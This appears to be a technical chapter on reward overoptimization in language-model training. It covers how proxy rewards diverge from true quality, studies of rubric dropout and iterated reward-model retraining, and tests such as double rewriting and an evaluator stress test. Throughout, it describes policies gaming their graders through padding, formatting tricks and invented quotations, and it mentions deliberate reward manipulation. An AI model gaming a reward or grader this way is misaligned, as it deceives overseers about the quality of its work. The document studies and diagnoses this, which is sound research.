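The guarantee of a rising line depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose a developer keeps only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, and compare an excellent answer of quality 1 with a worthless one of quality 0. The worthless answer needs a larger error to get over the threshold. How much this handicaps it depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

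| Distribution of the errors | Advantage of the excellent answer at threshold 3 | At threshold 5 | At threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17 times as likely to pass | 110 times | 15,000 times |
| Exponential | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Power law | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

The normal and exponential errors here have a standard deviation of 1, and the power-law errors exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-2.5}$. With normal errors, a higher threshold filters out poor answers more and more effectively. With exponential errors, raising the threshold cuts every answer's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad answers stops changing. Power-law errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning very large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. A high enough reward then almost certainly comes from one huge error, which can happen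 to any answer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the corresponding results for the goal itself. With exponential errors, its expected value levels off. With power-law errors and a goal that has a fixed maximum, it rises at first, then drops sharply and ends where it would have been with no selection. By their rough estimate for such errors, even a metric that has a 0.9 correlation with the goal can become counterproductive once the developer keeps less than the top 49% of cases. But if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the metric remains an excellent guide.

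*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy can behave almost exactly like the starting policy but very occasionally give an answer with an enormous reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its KL distance from the starting policy stays close to zero and the quality of its answers barely changes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids this severe form of the problem for a broad class of rewards, because the expected reward can grow only slowly with the number of draws.

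A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a rubric score, also rules out the runaway case. But squeezing an existing reward into a fixed range does nothing for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?*

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for a chat model's answers looked roughly normal, although its scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.03 points of reward at a KL distance of 13, far less than ordinary selection achieves at that distance.

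Light tails in the reward are still not enough, because the results for light-tailed errors assume that the errors are independent of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but vary most among poor answers, strong enough selection picks those poor answers and does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where selection eventually did harm, the reward still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when errors are correlated with quality and both are normal, quality keeps rising whatever the correlation, provided it varies more than the errors do. Otherwise it can fall. For example, with a quality variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, their formula gives a slope of −0.25, so average quality falls as the reward rises.

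Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse problems with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all normal. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy improves with the first few draws and eventually falls towards zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

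$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

draws. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, that is about 7 draws. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, it is about 3,000. A developer who tested up to 100 draws would see trouble in the first case and probably none in the second.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and coding problems, and found that wrong answers often had more variable scores than correct ones. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks and found few failures. The top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. However, they had only 32 answers per prompt, too few to reveal a failure that appears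 only after thousands of draws.

One of the six was a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, whose choices were 16.5 percentage points less accurate with 32 draws than with one. Kwa and colleagues had found light tails in a Starling model of the same size. The two results are compatible, because you can't tell from the spread of the scores alone whether the highest ones belong to good answers. In Gui and colleagues' data, a measure of that spread poorly predicted which combinations would benefit from a limit on the number of draws, while the correctness of top-scoring answers and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted it very well.

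### The same pattern without noise

A grader that makes no random errors can also produce a widening gap and a rising judge's score. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with a fixed program that passes or fails each answer. The program passes every correct answer and some wrong ones, and it always gives the same answer the same mark. If it passes a share $p$ of all answers, and a share $q$ of the passed answers are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$.

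Suppose training raises the pass rate $p$ from 40% to 70%, while the share of passing answers that are wrong, $q$, grows from 10% to 30%. Correct answers then rise from 36% to 49% of all answers, and wrong answers that pass rise from 4% to 21%. A perfect judge's score would rise by 13 points, even as the gap between the reward and that score grew fivefold. If $p$ then reaches 75% and $q$ reaches 40%, correct answers fall to 45%. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls only when the loss from the growing share of errors outweighs the gain from passing more answers. Until then, a policy that is learning to exploit its grader can look much like one trained on a noisy reward.

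Gao and colleagues also expect causal Goodhart to resemble regressional Goodhart in their experiments. In their example of answer length, the judge's score would rise only with the part of the reward increase that comes from better answers.

### Testing for noise

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that reducing the noise should slow the growth of the gap, which a developer can test. If an LLM judge supplies the training reward and scores the same answer inconsistently, the developer can average several gradings of each answer. Suppose this inconsistency accounts for 0.3 of the error variance of 0.5 in the earlier example. Averaging three gradings cuts that part to 0.1 and the total to 0.3, which raises the slope from 0.67 to 0.77. The gap should then grow by 0.23 for each point of reward instead of 0.33. If it grows as fast as before, inconsistent grading was not the cause.

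Another version takes less compute because it needs no new training. The developer selects answers by their scores from the judge, then has the judge grade the same answers again. An answer that earned a 3 the first time should average $3 \times 1.2/1.5 = 2.4$ the second time, because the 0.3 of variance from inconsistent grading doesn't carry over to the new grade. The expected quality is still 2, so of the one-point gap between the first score and expected quality, 0.6 came from inconsistent grading and 0.4 from error that the judge repeats.

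A trained reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so grading again reveals nothing about its noise. That noise comes from training, for example from the random starting weights and the order of the data. The equivalent test is to train a second reward model from a different random seed and have it score the answers that the first one selected. With the same variances, answers that the first model scores at 3 would average 2.4 from the second. Averaging several such models should reduce the gap, as Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest when they propose combining metrics to lower the variance. It would not remove the remaining 0.4, because models trained on the same comparisons learn the same mistakes.

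When the second reward model gives lower scores than the first, the cause may be regressional Goodhart, or the policy may have moved to answers unlike any in the models' training data. To tell these cases apart, the developer can measure how the two models' scores are related on the starting policy's answers, then check whether the same relation holds at late checkpoints. For example, if starting answers that get a 3 from the first model average 2.4 from the second, then under simple noise, answers that get a 3 should average 2.4 at any stage of training. If late answers with a 3 average only 1, the relation has changed, and noise of the original size can't explain the gap.

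## What does it mean when the judge's score rises and then falls?

If the judge's score rises and then falls while the training reward keeps climbing, independent, normally distributed noise can't fully explain the divergence. Extremal Goodhart is usually the first thing to suspect, because training may have moved the policy to answers unlike those the reward was built on. This rise and fall is common. Wang and colleagues find it across alignment methods and model sizes, sometimes before training completes one pass through the data.

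### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues measured the shape of the decline in their experiment, where the judge was a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained each small reward model on 90,000 labelled pairs of answers and used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

They plotted the judge's score against $d$, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, because KL distance behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

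$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score would rise if $\beta$ were zero, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different forms, not by deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the start of training, because its slope is infinite there.

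The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the judge's score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL distance of 4, which takes about 147 draws. The score then falls slowly, to 0.95 at 1,000 draws and 0.66 at 60,000, and returns to zero only at about 24 million. A developer who uses best-of-n with a few hundred draws might therefore never notice the decline.

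The position of the peak is much more sensitive to $\beta$ in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. With $\alpha = 0.6$, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.24 moves the peak from a KL distance of 55 to 20. The coefficients also differ between the two methods, so although best-of-n samples take less compute, a developer can't fit the coefficients on them and use the result to decide when to stop a training run.

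These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which the judge scored at 0.48. With 100 draws it picked a description of a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000 a definition of a pothole (0.55). The judge, whose scores defined quality in this experiment, therefore gave a wrong answer a higher score than the correct one.

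### Reading α and β as kinds of Goodhart's law

The training reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If noise had been the only flaw in the small reward models, the judge's score would also have grown in proportion to $d$, but with a lower slope. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the reward's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. Such noise can't produce the $\beta$ term, which they attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. They point out that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward models got larger, which is what we'd expect if larger models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

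This is a reasonable interpretation, but they didn't check separately whether the late answers were unlike the reward model's training data. The slope comparison is also approximate, because a straight line fit the training reward poorly for best-of-n.

Another of their results suggests the decline depended mainly on the reward model. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between the two scores. They had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model sooner. They tried only two policy sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range.

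The interpretation of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leads to a prediction about retraining. Suppose developers stop several times during training, collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The extra term contains $\beta$ but not $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$ and a total distance of 10, one round gives a score of 1.4 and two rounds give 2.8. A new reward model is trained on answers like the policy's current ones, so it is more reliable on them, but it has about as much noise as the old one. Retraining should therefore help with extremal Goodhart but not with regressional Goodhart.

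Gao and colleagues calculated this result but did not test it. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail for very large $k$, because each round would then be too short for the formula to apply. In practice, another round often means more labels in total, which can reduce noise as well.

### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments show the same rise and fall. Every 20 steps, a training judge and a stronger judge graded the same answers. The policies answered 1,000 difficult medical prompts from HealthBench, with rubrics written by physicians, and 368 prompts from the science benchmark ResearchQA.

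For the medical policy with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. The science policy's score from the stronger judge fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. By then the two judges disagreed on 43.5% of the science criteria, and in nearly all of those cases only the training judge gave credit.

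Yang and colleagues suspected that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", and a policy that finds an easy way to meet one of these can earn credit for it on every prompt whose rubric includes it. Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step but always keeps at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is missing. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

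The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the policies with 8 billion parameters:

| Share of criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout had little effect on the peaks but slowed the decline. The science score fell by 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria removed and by 16.4 with 50% removed, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The benefit was greatest on criteria that require real content. At step 600, the science policy met 55.9% of the comparison criteria with half the criteria removed, compared with 41.9% without dropout, while the share for examples was only slightly higher, at 63.4% compared with 59.5%. The reward on the training prompts,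 scored with the full rubric, hardly changed.

Removing 60% of the criteria left the medical average slightly lower than with no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. Dropping similar criteria together helped more than dropping them independently, by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differed most. That lowered the medical average to 27.0%, and they suggest it concentrated the pressure on criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

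Most of these figures come from a single run per setting, but Yang and colleagues trained the medical policy with 4 billion parameters twice with half the criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% with none dropped. The medical gains of one to three points are therefore no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from one run.

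The curves match what extremal Goodhart predicts, but they don't establish it as the cause. Late in training without dropout, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The training judge may have become unreliable only when such answers became common, or it may have scored them too highly all along. Su's test, which adds formatting to an untrained model's answers, could distinguish these explanations if it were repeated here with both judges. The success of dropout is evidence against random grading noise as the main cause, because dropout makes the reward noisier and should have made the decline worse if noise were the main cause.

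### Other causes of a decline

A score can also rise and fall when the reward makes the same mistake everywhere. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues optimized fixed, imperfect rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They attribute this pattern to limits on what a policy can do. At first the policy has room to improve in every direction, so pursuing a slightly wrong reward also improves the true one. When it reaches a limit, it has to give something up to gain more reward, and it may give up what counts most toward the true reward.

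A small example shows how this could work for written answers. Suppose an answer has room for 10 units, divided between accuracy $a$ and polish $s$. True quality is $2a + s$, but the training reward is $a + 2s$. The policy starts with 2 units of each and moves in the direction that raises the reward fastest:

| Stage | Accuracy | Polish | Training reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
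| Answer is full | 4 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| End of training | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Once an answer has no room left, the policy can gain reward only by replacing accuracy with polish. The reward's weights are equally wrong throughout training. The solution is to correct them, since a more careful grader that applied the same weights would not help. Length limits impose this kind of constraint in practice. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every late answer reached the maximum length, so part of the fall in the judge's score may have come from answers that ran out of room.

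Heavy-tailed errors in the training reward can also make the judge's score rise and then fall. But if those errors are independent of quality, strong selection only returns quality to its starting level, so a score that drops well below that level needs another explanation.

Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out from the curve alone. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can. They found that a larger policy overoptimized no more than a smaller one, which fits that view but is weak evidence about today's far more capable models.

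The evaluation judge may also be wrong, for example because it gives low scores to good answers written in a style that the policy has adopted. The most direct check is to have people compare answers from the peak checkpoint with answers from a late one, without telling them which is which. If they like the late answers at least as much, the judge's lower scores are probably wrong.

### A difference in kind or in degree?

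One could argue that regressional and extremal Goodhart are the same effect at different strengths of optimization. Every possible answer has a quality and a reward, so a single curve describes the overall relation between the two, and optimization only moves the policy along it. People call the shortfall regressional where the curve is a rising line and extremal where it bends down.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some support. In its model, the score falls even though the starting policy could already give every answer and training only makes the high-reward ones more likely. The reward ranks the answers correctly except for the best ones, whose order it reverses.

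Suppose the reward reverses the order of the better half of the answers. As training proceeds, the trained policy goes from beating 50% of the starting policy's answers to beating about 63%, then falls back towards 50%, because the highest reward belongs to an answer of middling quality. If the reward reverses only the best 10%, the trained policy ends up beating 90%. Errors among the worst answers matter little, since training soon makes those answers rare.

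The two cases still differ in what developers can predict and which answer they should choose. If noise is the only problem, they can measure it on ordinary answers and predict how much quality to expect from a higher reward, but if the relation bends at high rewards, those measurements won't reveal it. The answer with the highest reward is still the best choice when there is only noise, but not beyond a bend.

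The boundary between ordinary and extreme answers depends on how much data someone has. A flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 will probably be missing from a sample of 100 graded answers but easy to see in a sample of 100,000. It makes sense to treat the two kinds as different mechanisms, but the same flaw can look extremal to a team with few graded answers and predictable to a team with many.

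### Regrading the policy's current answers

A developer can test the extremal explanation by checking the reward on the answers that the policy gives now. The developer collects some pairs of answers from the starting policy and some from a late checkpoint, then has people or an exact check choose the better answer in each pair. If the reward agrees with those choices much less often on the late pairs, it is less reliable on the kind of answers the policy now gives. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw this in a simple two-dimensional task, where the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's choices dropped quickly during training.

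Collecting more of the original comparisons may not solve the problem. A reward model that is too simple to score every answer correctly will fit the kinds of answers that appear most often in its training data. Even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, the model would end up with the best fit for that policy's answers, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's.

Accuracy can also drop because answers from late in training are harder to tell apart, so a drop alone does not prove extremal Goodhart. In the earlier example, with a quality variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the reward was higher for the better of two answers about 80% of the time. If training makes the answers more alike and reduces the quality variance to 0.25, accuracy falls to about 70% with the same noise. A fair comparison of early and late accuracy needs pairs with similar differences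 in quality.

This objection applies to a drop that Zhang and colleagues report. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompts alone agreed with its own preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as mistakes, and two good answers are more likely to tie because they meet the same criteria. Ties are still a problem for training, since the reward doesn't favor the better answer.

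### Retraining on the policy's current answers

Retraining is a stronger test because it shows whether training the reward model on the new answers prevents the decline. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and then optimized the policy against it.

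In the first round, the judge's score collapsed once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Some of that improvement came from more data, since training on all the labels collected so far worked best. But the score also avoided the collapse when Wolf and colleagues used only the latest round's labels, which kept the amount of data the same as in the first round. This is good evidence for extremal Goodhart, because the main change in the reward model's training was which policy had written the answers.

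The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a small decline remained after four. This fits Gao and colleagues' prediction that retraining helps only up to a point, though the remaining decline could be noise.

The checkpoint from which training restarts also affects the result. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable improvement by returning to the original policy in every round. When they continued from the latest policy, it failed to recover after a second round of overoptimization, even with a new reward model. A developer who retrains the reward model but continues from an overoptimized checkpoint may see no improvement and wrongly rule out unfamiliar answers as the cause.

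New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit from the old ones. They retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those the current policy would be more likely to produce. The weight for a pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

On a summarization task, reweighting the labels raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%. At first sight this is strong evidence for extremal Goodhart, because the labels themselves did not change.

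But Ackermann and colleagues had also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its previous version instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain appeared without any retraining of the reward model. They also raised each weight to the power 0.001 to keep the training stable, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. This made the weights nearly equal, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the shift towards current answers helped.

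Retraining can also fail when extremal Goodhart is the right diagnosis. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study reward models that learn from the answers of the policy they are training. The policy produces poor answers that earn high rewards, and the next reward model is trained on them. In their analysis, this retraining can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of correcting them. In their experiments with small networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

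They prevent the collapse by adding a term to the policy's objective that accounts for how its answers will change the next reward model. For someone only running a diagnosis, their result is a reason to keep some older answers in the training data and repeat a failed test with a larger reward model.

If training uses an LLM judge with a rubric instead of a reward model, developers can revise the rubric after looking at better answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong answers and add criteria that separated them. Two answers to one medical prompt had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging. After four such comparisons per prompt, accuracy on the difficult pairs rose from 40.3% to 49.2%. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, the scores of policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while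 policies trained with rubrics refined on varied strong answers held their scores for much longer. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so the policies may partly have learned its preferences from the new criteria, but scores on benchmarks with expert-written rubrics followed the same pattern.

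## What does it mean when the gap follows one feature, such as length or formatting?

Sometimes most of the gap comes from answers that share a visible feature. For example, long answers may get much more credit from the training reward than from the judge, and the policy's answers may grow longer as the gap widens. This pattern suggests causal Goodhart, in which training increases a feature that used to accompany quality without increasing quality itself.

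Length is the usual example. A reward model may learn to score longer answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. The policy can then raise its reward by finding more to say, but it is easier to repeat itself, restate the question and add a summary, and this padding works on every prompt.

### Two readings of the same long answers

Gao and colleagues also offered an extremal interpretation of length, in which longer answers are better, but only up to the lengths in the reward model's training data. They mention that in other experiments with the same setup, their policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

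The two readings predict different results for answers of ordinary length. Suppose someone expands 100-word answers to 200 words and 800-word answers to 900 by explaining the same points more fully. If length only accompanied quality, readers should find neither group improved. If length helped up to a point, they should prefer the expanded versions of the short answers but not of the long ones.

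The remedies differ too. A length limit near the point where extra length stops helping may fix the extremal problem. It does much less for the causal one, because a policy can pad a 100-word answer to 200 words without going near the limit.

### Selecting long answers and making answers longer

Garrabrant explains in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that you can recognize causal Goodhart because it goes away when you pick existing cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the proxy. Best-of-n only picks among existing answers, so it should be immune. But Gao and colleagues, whose experiments included best-of-n, describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to look similar.

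A simple example shows how far these views conflict. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its information $I$ and its padding $W$, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Quality is $I$, but the reward is the length, $I + W$. A sampled answer that is 2 units longer than average contains, on average, 1 extra unit of information and 1 of padding. Best-of-n therefore raises quality by half as much as it raises the reward, just as it would if padding were random noise. But a policy that learns only to pad can raise the reward by 2 without improving quality.

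In Garrabrant's terms, the loss under best-of-n is regressional Goodhart, and only the padding policy shows causal Goodhart. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes the same distinction as seeing versus doing. Quality among answers that happen to be long, $P(Q \mid L)$, can differ from quality after someone makes answers long, $P(Q \mid \text{do}(L))$.

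Garrabrant's rule applies only if the correlation holds among the cases someone is choosing between. For example, hard questions might get long, informative answers and easy questions short ones, while the longer answers to any one question are no better than the shorter ones. Length would then correlate with quality across the dataset. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so selecting for length would only add padding.

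Reinforcement learning isn't purely an intervention either. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal trained policy only changes how often the starting policy's answers appear:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that drawing many answers and picking one with probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$ approaches the same policy. In the small model, this ideal policy gains information and padding in equal amounts, as best-of-n does. Real training doesn't reach the ideal. It adjusts parameters that affect every answer, and a habit of padding probably spreads to new prompts more easily than knowledge of any one topic.

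Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning can therefore show whether training does something that selection doesn't. The comparison should be made at equal training reward, because the two methods use KL distance so differently. Suppose both raise the reward by 2 in the small model, and the judge measures quality accurately. If both also raise the judge's score by 1, training is behaving like selection. If the trained policy raises the judge's score by only 0.2 and writes longer answers, it has probably learned to pad them.

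A larger gap under reinforcement learning doesn't prove causal Goodhart, since training can also reach strange answers that the starting policy would almost never produce, where extremal errors are more likely. When Gao and colleagues plotted the judge's score against the training reward, reinforcement learning had a larger gap than best-of-n early on, as causal Goodhart would predict, but its judge score later reached a higher peak. We can't tell from two average scores which features of the answers produced either result.

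### Rewriting answers and grading them again

The main test for causal Goodhart is to change only the suspected feature, then score the original and rewritten answers with both graders. Su ran this kind of test with one grader by reformatting the untrained model's answers.

Suppose developers pad a sample of the starting policy's answers without adding or removing any claims. They measure each grader's scores in standard deviations over the original answers, and padding raises the training reward by 0.4. During training, the policy added about the same amount of padding, the reward rose by 1.0 and the judge's score rose by 0.5, so the gap grew by 0.5. What this means depends on how the judge scored the padded sample:

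| Effect of padding on the judge's score | Growth of the gap that padding explains | Rise in the judge's score that padding doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 of 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 of 0.5 | 0.2 |

If padding has no effect on the judge's score, padding explains most of the divergence, and causal Goodhart is a good diagnosis. The judge's score must then have risen by 0.5 for another reason, perhaps better content.

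If padding raises the judge's score by 0.3, most of the divergence needs another explanation. The developers also have to find out why the score rises at all. Readers may find the longer versions clearer, in which case the reward is only slightly too high. Or both graders may overrate length, in which case 0.3 of the judge's apparent improvement is a shared error. The scores are the same in both cases, so people have to compare the padded answers with the originals.

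Such a comparison is worth the expense. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for biases such as favoring answers that agree too much with the user, are wordy but uninformative, or make vague claims. Across all the biases, the models' preferences conflicted with those of most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations.

The arithmetic in the example assumes that a standard deviation represents the same difference in quality for both graders, and that padding has the same effect in every answer. Developers can rely less on the second assumption by removing padding from late answers instead of adding it to early ones. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a quite different effect from removing it from answers that have it. Removal is more relevant for explaining a divergence because the late answers have the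 large gap.

### When the rewrite changes something else

A language model usually does the rewriting, and it rarely changes only what it was asked to change. Reber and colleagues show the problem with a deliberately silly feature, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening. One of these reviews had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o also corrected its spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

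The solution is to have the model rewrite the answer again to restore the feature, and then compare the two rewrites. After the second rewrite, the review started with a vowel again and still scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. With more typos, the estimate from single rewrites got worse, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. The method is cheap enough for routine use, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

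Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. They estimated a much larger effect of length when they simply compared the rewards of long and short answers than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such simple comparisons. The developers of one model had built it to correct biases in another, including a bias toward length. Double rewriting indicated that it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalize complexity instead. A gap that follows length across a set of answers is therefore a reason to run the rewriting test, but it isn't yet evidence that either grader responds to length.

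Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the first condition for some features. When GPT-5-mini rated the quality of direct rewrites on a 10-point scale, those that added a feature averaged 9.4 and those that removed one averaged 8.0. Evidence-guided rewriting, a more careful procedure, raised the averages to 9.6 and 9.3. Removing padding from late answers is the more relevant test, but it probably needs more checking by hand.

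Developers also have to guess which feature to rewrite. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) automates the guessing with a language model that repeatedly proposes and tests features, looking for those that a reward model favors and an LLM judge disfavors. It found that a high-ranking reward model from the company Skywork often preferred answers with redundant spaces between words. Lamparth and colleagues report that, of 17 candidate features tested on a Skywork model, 10 were favored by the reward model and disfavored by the judge, including a made-up quotation from a named official. The method looks only for disagreements, so it would miss a feature that both graders overrate. A policy also won't necessarily learn to exploit every bias the method finds.

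### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned rewriting into an automatic check that runs during training. For each answer, the Evaluator Stress Test produces five versions with a different format, for example with bullet points in place of paragraphs. It also produces five versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. The test measures how far the grader's score falls, on average, after each kind of change, and computes the share that comes from format:

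$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

An answer with $G$ above about 0.6 counts as suspicious. In one example, a clear summary lost 0.08 points when its format changed and 0.15 when its content did, so $G$ was about 0.35. A repetitive answer full of bullet points and headers lost 0.31 points when its format changed but gained 0.12 when its content did, which gives a $G$ of about 1.6. The judge had scored that answer at 8.2 out of 10 and people at 5.1. (Akter and colleagues say that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither change raises the score.)

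The evaluation covered four tasks, including summarization and long-form question answering, with two policy sizes, two training methods and two judges. Three people labelled each of 1,200 pairs of answers. The full detector combined the stress test with a check on the policy's reasoning and a measure of how well the judge's scores tracked human ratings.

The detector's headline precision is 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that people also considered gaming), and its headline recall is 78.6% (the share of gaming cases that it flagged). These match the figures for its best combination of task and judge, summarization with GPT-4. A separate analysis of the full detector on all 1,200 cases gives 71.7% and 75.2%, which are probably the better figures to use. People found gaming in about 17% of cases. At that rate, the detector would correctly flag about 130 of every 1,000 cases, wrongly flag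 about 50, and miss about 40.

The stress test contributed slightly more than either of the other two components. Without it, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.734 to 0.694.

Changing the format can't expose problems unrelated to format. The stress test alone detected only 11–18% of answers with confident false claims, flattery or invented citations, while the comparison with human ratings detected 67–71%. The format changes also keep an answer's length within 5% of the original, so padding must be tested separately.

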